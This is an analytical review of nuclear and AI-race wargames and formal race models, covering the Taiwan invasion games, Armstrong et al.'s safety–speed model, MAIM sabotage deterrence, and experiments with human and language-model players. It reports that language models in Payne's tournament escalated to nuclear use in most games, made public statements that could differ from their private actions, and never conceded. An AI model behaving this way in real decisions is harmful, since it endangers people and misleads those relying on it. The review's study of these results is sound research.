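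Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, examined whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In the game used to study this, some nuclear players had only traditional weapons, which permanently destroy several areas of the map. Others also had two tailored weapons, a precise low-yield weapon and one that briefly disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

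The type of weapon is not one of the six possible causes, but early tests of the game provided some evidence about realism. Even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played, so the designers drew a map unlike any real one and avoided having a red country. The tests show that realism affects play, but not whether it makes players more careful.

Whether people played online or in person may also have affected who won. Each of the three countries won about a third of the online games, but the country without nuclear weapons won the board games considerably more often than either of the others. The designers could not tell whether people behaved differently face to face or whether there were too few board games to judge.

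In SIGNAL, the penalty for using a nuclear weapon is about the same as for using other military capabilities. The designers added no further penalty because they feared it would bias players against nuclear use, and they left players to set their own norms and punishments. But a low penalty is also an assumption, as it was in the RAND mathematicians' game. The game also ends after the fifth round, so a player who attacks near the end has less retaliation to fear. How often players use nuclear weapons in SIGNAL is therefore weak evidence about real governments. A difference between two versions of the game is more trustworthy, because both versions have the same penalties and ending.

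### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and MIT ran a game that began with a large war already under way. In *Confronting Armageddon*, Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024) report on 15 runs of the game, which simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players commanded the American, Japanese and Chinese forces in the region, and about a third of them were senior officers, former high officials or senior scholars who had worked in government. Two runs took place at Endicott House, where Bloomfield had held his Polish game in 1958.

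Three of the 15 runs ended in a general nuclear war with hundreds of millions of casualties. Five ended with a Chinese withdrawal, and five with a ceasefire that left China an enclave on Taiwan. One returned to the prewar status quo, and one was still undecided when play stopped.

Some teams exploded a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Apart from these cases, a team used nuclear weapons first in eight runs, and each time it believed it was losing. Seven were China teams. The eighth was an American team that had suffered heavy early losses and wrongly thought it was heading for defeat. After China's first use, the ending depended heavily on the American reply:

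| American reply | Runs | How the war ended |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| Attacked cities or targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war |
| Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan with nuclear weapons | 1 | Return to the situation before the war |

These results count against the view that any nuclear use must lead to all-out war. They are little comfort, however, because the category of general war is narrow. The three general wars do not include the run in which the American team struck first. That team fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, which would probably have killed at least 10 million people immediately. China's reply caused several million American casualties, and the war ended with a Chinese enclave. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What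 Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, writes that China destroyed several American cities in both runs in which the United States attacked its nuclear forces. By his account, cities were destroyed in five of the 15 wars.

The games strongly support the idea that a losing side is the most likely to use nuclear weapons. In twelve runs the invasion came close to defeat, and the China team used nuclear weapons in seven of them. But a formal combat model put the teams in this position. Under its probability tables, China usually had early successes and then lost much of its landing fleet, so its troops ran short of supplies between the third and fifth weeks. With different tables, the American teams might have been desperate more often.

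The organisers told players to play their best game instead of following any government's plans. General nuclear war can therefore happen without a doctrine like the one in Proud Prophet. The players were still under pressure, because their instructions warned that failure "would carry national and personal consequences".

Control's role makes the frequency of nuclear use hard to interpret. The players could only recommend using nuclear weapons to their governments, which Control played. Control approved every request so that the researchers could see what happened next, but the players weren't told it would. Michaels has asked why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice. Much of the answer is that a political leader can refuse, and these games left that out. Cancian and colleagues think leaders would more often restrain their commanders than push them, and they warn against reading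 the results as probabilities.

Between runs, the researchers varied whether American forces could attack mainland China with conventional weapons and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. Neither made much difference. If the high-altitude explosions count, China teams were the first to use nuclear weapons four times when they had low-yield weapons and five times when they did not. They never seriously considered a nuclear reply to conventional attacks on the mainland, or to the accidental sinking of their missile submarines.

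With only two or three runs of each combination, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. CNAS, another Washington think tank, held two exercises about a Taiwan war, and in one of them Red answered attacks on its mainland by hitting Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon (CNAS 2023). After two more exercises, CNAS (2024) concluded that the two sides might keep exchanging small nuclear strikes without a general war. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* also found that nuclear escalation could stay short of general war. But its scenario introduced the escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise is poor evidence about why players would escalate.

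### Why the other causes are hard to test

The starting point has more support than the other five causes, mainly because these studies did not vary the others. None compared officials with students in the same crisis, or gave half of its teams a plan that called for nuclear weapons. In every run of the Taiwan games, teams could send each other a note with ceasefire terms after each turn, which may have helped to end some of the wars. Control also approved nuclear requests in every run.

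Recruiting enough experts is a large part of the problem. Suppose general nuclear war follows in 20% of runs, as it did in the Taiwan games, and private talks between the two sides would cut this to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 runs with private talks and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With new players for each run, and the Taiwan games' average of nearly six players per run, that would take more than 2,000 experts. Ordinary volunteers are easier to find, but Pauly's comparison of officials with undergraduates suggests that they may play differently from experts.

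### When language models play

Language models can play a crisis game hundreds of times, and researchers tried this with earlier models in 2024. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a direct comparison with people, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave an American-Chinese crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and could not meaningfully represent differences between opponents. These results weighed against replacing human players with those models, which are now long out of date.

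Payne's own tournament used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public statement of intent and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

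At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out attacks were rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents turned two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

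One of the accidents shows that leaders who mean to keep a war limited can still lose control of it, which Schelling's Berlin games had been unable to test. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation changed them into an all-out attack, and GPT-5.2's opponent had no way of knowing that this was unintended. But Payne decided how often accidents would happen, so the tournament cannot show how likely such a loss of control is.

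GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When the game was about to end, a losing side had little reason to wait, much like the China teams whose invasion was failing. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines included crises over a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, while those without concerned alliances and shifts of power. Averch and Lavin's games had the same weakness. Language models make games easier to repeat, but researchers still have to hold the other conditions constant.

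The rules also made nuclear weapons useful. Two games ended exactly at the deadline with a nuclear strike that counted as a knockout. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of the games with one. A person or program trying to win such a game has a good reason to escalate.

A different simulation produced far less American nuclear use. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used GPT-5.1 to run each of its scenarios of a conflict with China 100 times, and the United States used nuclear weapons first in roughly 5% of runs. The figure excludes Chinese first use, and the model, rules and scenarios all differed from Payne's, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they show that neither is a general rate at which language models use nuclear weapons.

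### Can models stand in for people?

Panda and Andrew Reddie, who helped to design SIGNAL, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between language models provide data only about language models. They suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

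This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie have not tested it, and they admit that it is hard to know how a model weighs what it has learned. It still weakens one of Payne's conclusions. He finds support for Schelling's and Kahn's theories in the models' reasoning, but the models learned from literature those two men helped create. The same problem arose in the 1960s with officials who had read Schelling.

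Panda and Reddie's broader objection is slightly overstated. A program can be useful evidence about people if researchers have shown that it responds as people do. Payne says that simulations need calibrating against human reasoning before anyone relies on them. The one direct comparison he cites found large differences between models and people, and his tournament had no human players. Language models therefore cannot yet replace people in research on why human players cross the nuclear threshold.

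They can still help with that research. Two models without access to each other's plans may produce a sequence of moves that the designer never considered, which people can then play out. Designers could also use them to find faults in a game's rules before the experts arrive. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, help Control judge unusual moves, and search the notes afterwards.

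Schneider and colleagues' game would be a good test of whether models could do more. It has no live opponent, it offers a fixed list of actions, and 115 human teams have already played it. Because a model may have learned the published results, researchers would need to write a new crisis of the same kind and give it to both models and new human teams. The models would have to use nuclear weapons as often as the people did, and also become bolder when they had the cyber weapon and more cautious when they were vulnerable to one, to about the same degree as the people.

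## AI race models and the games played on the same subject

An AI race model is a formal model of companies or states competing to build powerful AI, who usually have to trade safety against speed. People have also played games about this competition since 2018. The games mostly fit the models' main result, that competition makes developers less careful, but their designers usually start the players in a race. The games are more informative about what the models leave out, such as governments that attack whoever is ahead and officials who cannot tell whether a claimed breakthrough is real.

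### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

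A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the rival's average payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, and its average payoff is then just below s − Δ too. So it has a reason to undercut the leader only if

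s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ ÷ e, the most caution it can take without tempting the rival, or complete safety if Δ ÷ e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8, although neither team's capability has changed.

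The formula gives the safest equilibrium. At an enmity of 0.5, there are also less safe equilibria, in which the rival can cut its precautions further than it has any reason to and the leader has to follow, down to a safety level of 0.2 at worst. At an enmity of 1, there is only one equilibrium.

Both teams might gain from an agreement to be completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, it would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader kept to the agreement, the rival could drop its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get a payoff of almost 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing when the leader wins, however safely, so it has no reason to agree.

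In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, are surprisingly never at greater risk of disaster than teams that know more. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own (private knowledge), and a 42% risk if both teams know both capabilities (public knowledge). A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. At lower levels of enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

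### What newer models add

In the 2013 model, every team chooses once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race like this cannot represent how well developers observe each other or how they coordinate over time. In its own model, firms advance the technology and decide when to stop. If the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. When firms observe each other imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

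*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, which also advances over time. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all make a slower pace easier to sustain. But racing by both firms may remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

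*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The 2013 model, in which ignorance is safest, differs in that a team cannot react to what it sees. A firm that meets its rival repeatedly can slow down on condition that the rival does too, but it needs to be able to check whether the rival has.

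The newer models also differ on whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not. If a catastrophe would cause a player a loss of D and has the same probability q whether the player deploys its AI or waits, the expected loss is qD either way, so the size of D doesn't affect the choice. But if waiting lowered the probability to r, it would reduce the expected loss by (q − r)D, and with a large enough D that reduction would outweigh any prize. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether one player's restraint makes everyone safer.

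*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the winner uncertain and lets countries choose a moratorium. A country that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W has much the same role as enmity. The paper gives a racing country a safety level of 0.85. Suppose two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause, and racing alone raises a country's chance to 73%. If only the winner's precautions matter, as in the 2013 model, the average payoffs are:

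- both pause: 1 − 0.5W each
- one races while the other pauses: about 0.89 − 0.27W for the one that races

Neither country gains by breaking the moratorium if W is below about 0.47. But when W is between about 0.21 and 0.47, each would race if it expected the other to. In the 2013 model, two equal teams that knew they were equal would take no precautions, even with very little enmity. The moratorium is possible in this model because racing still carries a risk and no longer guarantees a win.

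The models focus on different problems. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* weighs the benefit of moving first against the perceived risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

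### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these teams can attack another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put force at the centre of their proposal for managing the competition. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate others through AI before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

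They also reuse the idea of an escalation ladder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, suggests possible rungs. Saboteurs could begin with cyberattacks or by secretly corrupting a model, and in more extreme cases destroy data centres or the supply of chips. The paper's precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

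The nuclear comparison is limited because a government retaliates after an obvious nuclear attack, while a saboteur must act before a rival finishes its AI and so must know how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to know than the proposal implies, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether governments would recognise the critical threshold in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear, that sabotage might not stop a project, and that enormous stakes and great uncertainty would make the calculations volatile.

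These objections are connected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival completed a dangerous project, and would lose 20 to retaliation if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile once the state thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is dangerous. A state that acted on such weak suspicions could be wrong four times out of five. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%, and the rival can take more risks before sabotage becomes worthwhile.

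*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone has missed the message. It also predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any such regime temporary. But it acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation.

That comparison matters to the proposal's defenders. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that if states would threaten sabotage anyway, it is sensible to make the threats more stable. MIRI agrees that states would not stay passive, but doubts that MAIM would be stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses formal games that include mutual sabotage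 as an equilibrium, though both sides may be worse off in it than if neither had attacked.

Some RAND analysts would rather reduce the incentive to strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, believes MAIM creates a constant danger of pre-emptive attack and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's progress, whoever is ahead. In the example above, if better defences meant that a rival's success caused a loss of 40 instead of 100, sabotage would be worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeded 50%.

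### Games with human players

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form game, and its developers made it more rule-bound in 2019. Players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

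Facilitators ran 43 games over four years. Technology companies in the games generally ended up racing, and told governments that they cared about safety while "often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The developers concluded from the facilitators' experience that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial, and that the interests of companies and countries are hard to align.

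*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the finding about military force as evidence against an AI race between the United States and China, but states it more strongly than Axios does. It says the game "regularly observes" direct military conflict, where Axios says "sometimes". It also quotes the developers' explanation that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy afterwards, a state that had fallen behind could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. This is a believable motive, but a modeller would also need to know how many of the 43 games involved military conflict and what the attackers knew about the leader's progress.

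*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer RAND series, the "Day After" AGI exercises. Between ten and sixteen people, whom RAND selects for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours discussing a crisis, usually as senior advisers to the American president. RAND writes the two stages of the crisis in advance and nobody plays an opponent, so the exercises are closer to structured discussions than to wargames.

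*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about an American-Chinese race. In the first stage, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on an attempt to build AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who believed these claims and thought the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

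Smith and colleagues describe four runs of a different scenario, in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and investigators later trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In 2026 Shenk, Chessen and colleagues reported on ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. Those exercises concerned misuse and a pandemic, so they offer little evidence about racing.

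The organisers' claims for the series vary. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND has run hundreds of these simulations and that they help to "test strategies". Rich Girven, one of the organisers, calls the reports a growing body of evidence about human reasoning. Smith and colleagues have the more modest aim of finding out which questions officials would ask and which plans and capabilities those officials would want. They leave judgements about the best policies until there are more runs. More runs would show how often American experts give the same advice, but not how China would respond to it.

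The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid progress in AI, offers a tabletop exercise that can last six hours or more. Roughly 25 such exercises contributed to the scenario, according to a teaching guide to *AI 2027*. Players have also tried a version in which the American government leads an international agreement to pause. One player thought the team playing China could have done better by pushing for a deal earlier. Another complained that the umpire had too little time to work out the effects of creative strategies. Because the exercises helped shape the scenario, any resemblance between the two is not independent support for it.

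A much simpler game allows more definite comparisons. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people matched in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

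The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move mattered most. In the fullest version of that analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra pay from Unsafe choices at no risk.

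*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the experiment with language models, which played more extreme strategies than people had.

### Where play supports the models and where it departs from them

Competition puts pressure on safety in the games, as it does in the models. Companies in Intelligence Rising neglected safety, and many people in the experiment chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. But both designs encourage this, because everyone in Intelligence Rising wants to develop transformative AI, and Unsafe had a higher payoff in every round of the experiment, whatever the opponent did.

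The experiment is also a poor test of the 2013 model's more specific predictions. In that model, a larger gap makes both teams more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.4. In the experiment, players who were behind tended to take more risks. But a disaster in the model harms everyone, while a setback in the experiment harmed only the winner, so losing teams in the model and losing players in the experiment had different incentives.

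The games differ most clearly from race models in their actors. Race models usually have a fixed set of similar competitors. Intelligence Rising has companies and governments with different aims, and the companies misled governments about their priorities. A model with only one kind of team cannot include this deception or a government that enters the race by attacking the leader. The RAND exercises are weaker evidence on this point because a company's request for government help was written into the scenario beforehand.

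Participants in RAND's exercises also disagreed about what counted as AGI and whether reaching it first would give a lasting advantage, and their advice depended on their answers. Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread so quickly that the competition has no finish line and a temporary lead will bring only small rewards. None of the games can show which view is right, because Intelligence Rising makes transformative AI the goal, the experiment gives a prize to whoever is ahead at the end, and RAND's exercises stop before anyone learns what the advantage was worth.

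The 2013 model compares three levels of information about capabilities, but whatever its teams know is always true. RAND's participants had to judge claims from a company that wanted money and an intelligence report about a foreign plan, either of which might have been exaggerated. They asked for ways to check such claims before acting on them. A model could include false claims by letting a team announce a capability it doesn't have. A rival might then cut its precautions to catch up with a breakthrough that never happened.

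Most race models leave out bargaining, although Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and making agreements. Some of RAND's participants recommended an understanding with China, which is evidence that American experts would consider one. Nobody played China in the exercise, so we can't judge from it whether China would accept. Events outside the games are better evidence that the two governments can at least talk. CNAS (2026) reports that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

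MAIM depends on legible threats, as nuclear deterrence did. The attacks in Intelligence Rising show that some players would use force against a leading project, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They also look like failures of deterrence, since the leader had gone ahead anyway. But the public accounts do not establish whether the attackers had warned the leader, or whether the leader had understood the warning and decided to take the risk. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the threat was unclear, unbelievable or too weak.

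The lower rungs of a sabotage ladder are covert, and RAND's cyberattack scenario suggests why that is a problem. A government that cannot identify its attacker does not know whose demands to meet, and it might blame a rival for damage done by a criminal or a faulty AI system. RAND wrote this uncertainty into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show how often it would arise. But the participants made incompatible recommendations, which shows how much could depend on who or what caused the damage.

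## When a game should change an AI race model

Suppose an AI race model includes an assumption, A, such as that no government will attack a rival's project. If players in a game then do attack one, the case for changing the model has four premises:

1. The model assumes A.
2. Players in the role that the model describes acted against A.
3. The situation caused them to do so, rather than the rules, Control or the choice of players.
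4. Real decision-makers resemble the players in the way that matters.

Therefore, the modeller should revise A.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give about a 41% chance to all four being true (0.8⁴).

### How the premises can fail

Officials in Schelling's Berlin games would not escalate. This surprised Schelling, but it agreed with the formal theory of brinkmanship, which had never assumed that leaders were reckless, so the games counted against his forecast and not the theory. It would be easy to misread a game about AI as evidence against a race model, since the word "race" suggests more recklessness than the mathematics may imply. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team with a big enough lead takes every precaution, so a game in which such a team is careful is consistent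 with the model.

It can also be unclear who acted against the assumption. Accounts of Proud Prophet disagree about whether Red or Blue made the jump to all-out war, so a modeller does not know whose behaviour to change in the model. Public summaries of AI games often have similar gaps. They report that governments attacked the leading project but do not list the moves that led to the attack.

Even a clear record may reflect the umpires' choices more than the players'. In RAND's South Flank game of 1964, Red told Control it was willing to yield, and Control changed a smaller country's behaviour to keep the crisis going. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, warns that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris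 with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That higher risk was the moderator's judgement, so the session is not evidence that export bans lead to war.

Players may also differ from the people they represent. Pauly found that American officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) note in *Wargames as Data* that some scholars insist on studying policy elites, while others think elites and the public differ little. Even the right players may not think as they would in a real crisis. Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players would think the same way if real cities were at stake.

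Designers struggle to isolate a cause and keep the players' behaviour lifelike in the same game. Reddie and colleagues call this part of the "wargamer's trilemma", the trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. If a designer removes detail to isolate one cause, the players may lose information that would have driven a real leader's decisions. If the detail stays, nobody can tell which part of it affected the players' choices. Some players of SIGNAL, the rule-bound nuclear game, supplied their own detail. They treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

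### What a handful of games can show

The number of games a modeller needs depends on what A claims. If A is that no government would ever attack the leader, one attack is enough to refute it, provided the game satisfies the other premises. If A is that such attacks are rare, the modeller has to estimate a rate, and a single game is almost useless for that. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) explains that a game played once shows "a" possible future, which need not be the most likely one.

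RAND's social scientists played four rounds of their Cold War Game without a nuclear war. If the true chance of nuclear war in each round was p, the chance of four rounds without one was (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 53%. So at 95% confidence, the four rounds are compatible with a true rate as high as about 53%.

The same kind of calculation gives these ranges:

| Result | True rates compatible with it at 95% confidence |
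|---|---|
| No nuclear use in 4 games | 0% to about 53% |
| Nuclear use in 2 of 26 games | about 1% to 25% |
| General nuclear war in 3 of 15 games | about 4% to 48% |
| General nuclear war in 1 of 1 game | 5% to 100% |

(The first and last rows put the whole 5% chance of error at one end of the range, and the middle rows split it between the two ends.)

Pauly's study covered 26 games, but the figure of two in the second row is invented. The third row is the set of Taiwan games from 2024, and the last is Proud Prophet, which rules out only rates below 5%. Proud Prophet shows that a war fought under those plans and rules can end in general nuclear war, but it provides very little evidence about how often that would happen.

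Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the games are independent and represent the crises the modeller cares about. RAND's four rounds had the same designers, and all 15 Taiwan games began with the same invasion. When games share designers, players or umpires, their results tend to agree, and each new game adds less information. If the correlation between any two of n games is r, together they are worth about

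n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent games. With an invented correlation of 0.3, 26 games are worth about three.

Running a game more times cannot make its scenario representative, because even a thousand runs from one opening would give precise outcome rates only for that opening. Brewer complained in 1974 that almost nobody had studied how much the scenario affects play.

Counting individual moves as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. In the AI race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions from only 172 pairs of players, and their statistics allowed for the fact that the players in each pair were reacting to each other. A report on an AI strategy game would overstate its certainty if it treated every turn as a new observation.

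### How AI differs from nuclear war

Unlike a nuclear war, the AI race is already under way. Companies decide how long to test a model, when to release it and what to tell governments, and some of this becomes public. Tecott advises scholars not to use wargames for questions that readily available real-world data can answer. A modeller of the AI race can often check a hypothesis from a game against what companies have done. This makes the inference stronger than it was for nuclear war, except about events that have not happened, such as an attack on a data centre to stop a rival's project.

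AI races also have few decision-makers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Game organisers may be able to recruit some of the leaders or people who work closely with them. But if the outcome depends on a few unusual founders, the average behaviour of other experts may predict it poorly.

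Some real decision-makers already take part in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played Cabinet members in an AI crisis. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) reports that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. These rehearsals cover the aftermath of a disaster rather than the race before it, so they do not test race models directly.

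Using real leaders makes it much easier to argue that the players resemble the decision-makers, but real leaders have a reason to look careful. If a chief executive skips safety tests in a game, a regulator or a rival might want to see the record. Leaders' restraint in a game is therefore weaker evidence than their recklessness would be. The game may also change their plans, in which case it no longer shows what they would have done without it.

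AI has no settled doctrine comparable to NATO's, so players in an AI game, unlike Blue in Proud Prophet, have no official plan to follow. This makes it easier to attribute their choices to the situation, but it also means a modeller has no official statement to test. Governments that later adopt a doctrine may also behave differently from the players.

Fast-changing technology mostly weakens the inference from a game to an AI race model. If a game assumes that companies need a year to copy a rival's advance, we may learn little from it once they need only a month. Reports of a game's results should therefore list the technical assumptions behind them, so that readers can tell when the results are out of date.

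AI systems may become actors in the race, and researchers can put the actual system in the game, which wasn't possible with Khrushchev. But the result depends heavily on which system they choose. *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the AI race experiment with language models. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. A finding about one of these systems may not apply to its successor.

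An AI system also has to understand the game before its choices can be evidence against a theory of strategy. The same study tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and concluded that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate.

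When language models serve as umpires as well as players, causes are even harder to separate, because the text they generate determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result (Matlin 2026, *Position*). Matlin argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now the games are useful mainly for finding faults in AI agents.

### Simple models and biased games

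Many modellers would object that a simple model is supposed to isolate one mechanism, so players who behave differently do not refute it. In the 2013 race model, enmity between teams can raise the risk of disaster even if their capabilities stay the same. That result still holds within the model if players in a game bomb a data centre. Brewer also valued simple models, because they are clear and easy to manipulate and can help identify which measurements are most needed, but he thought they were usually too narrow to solve real problems directly.

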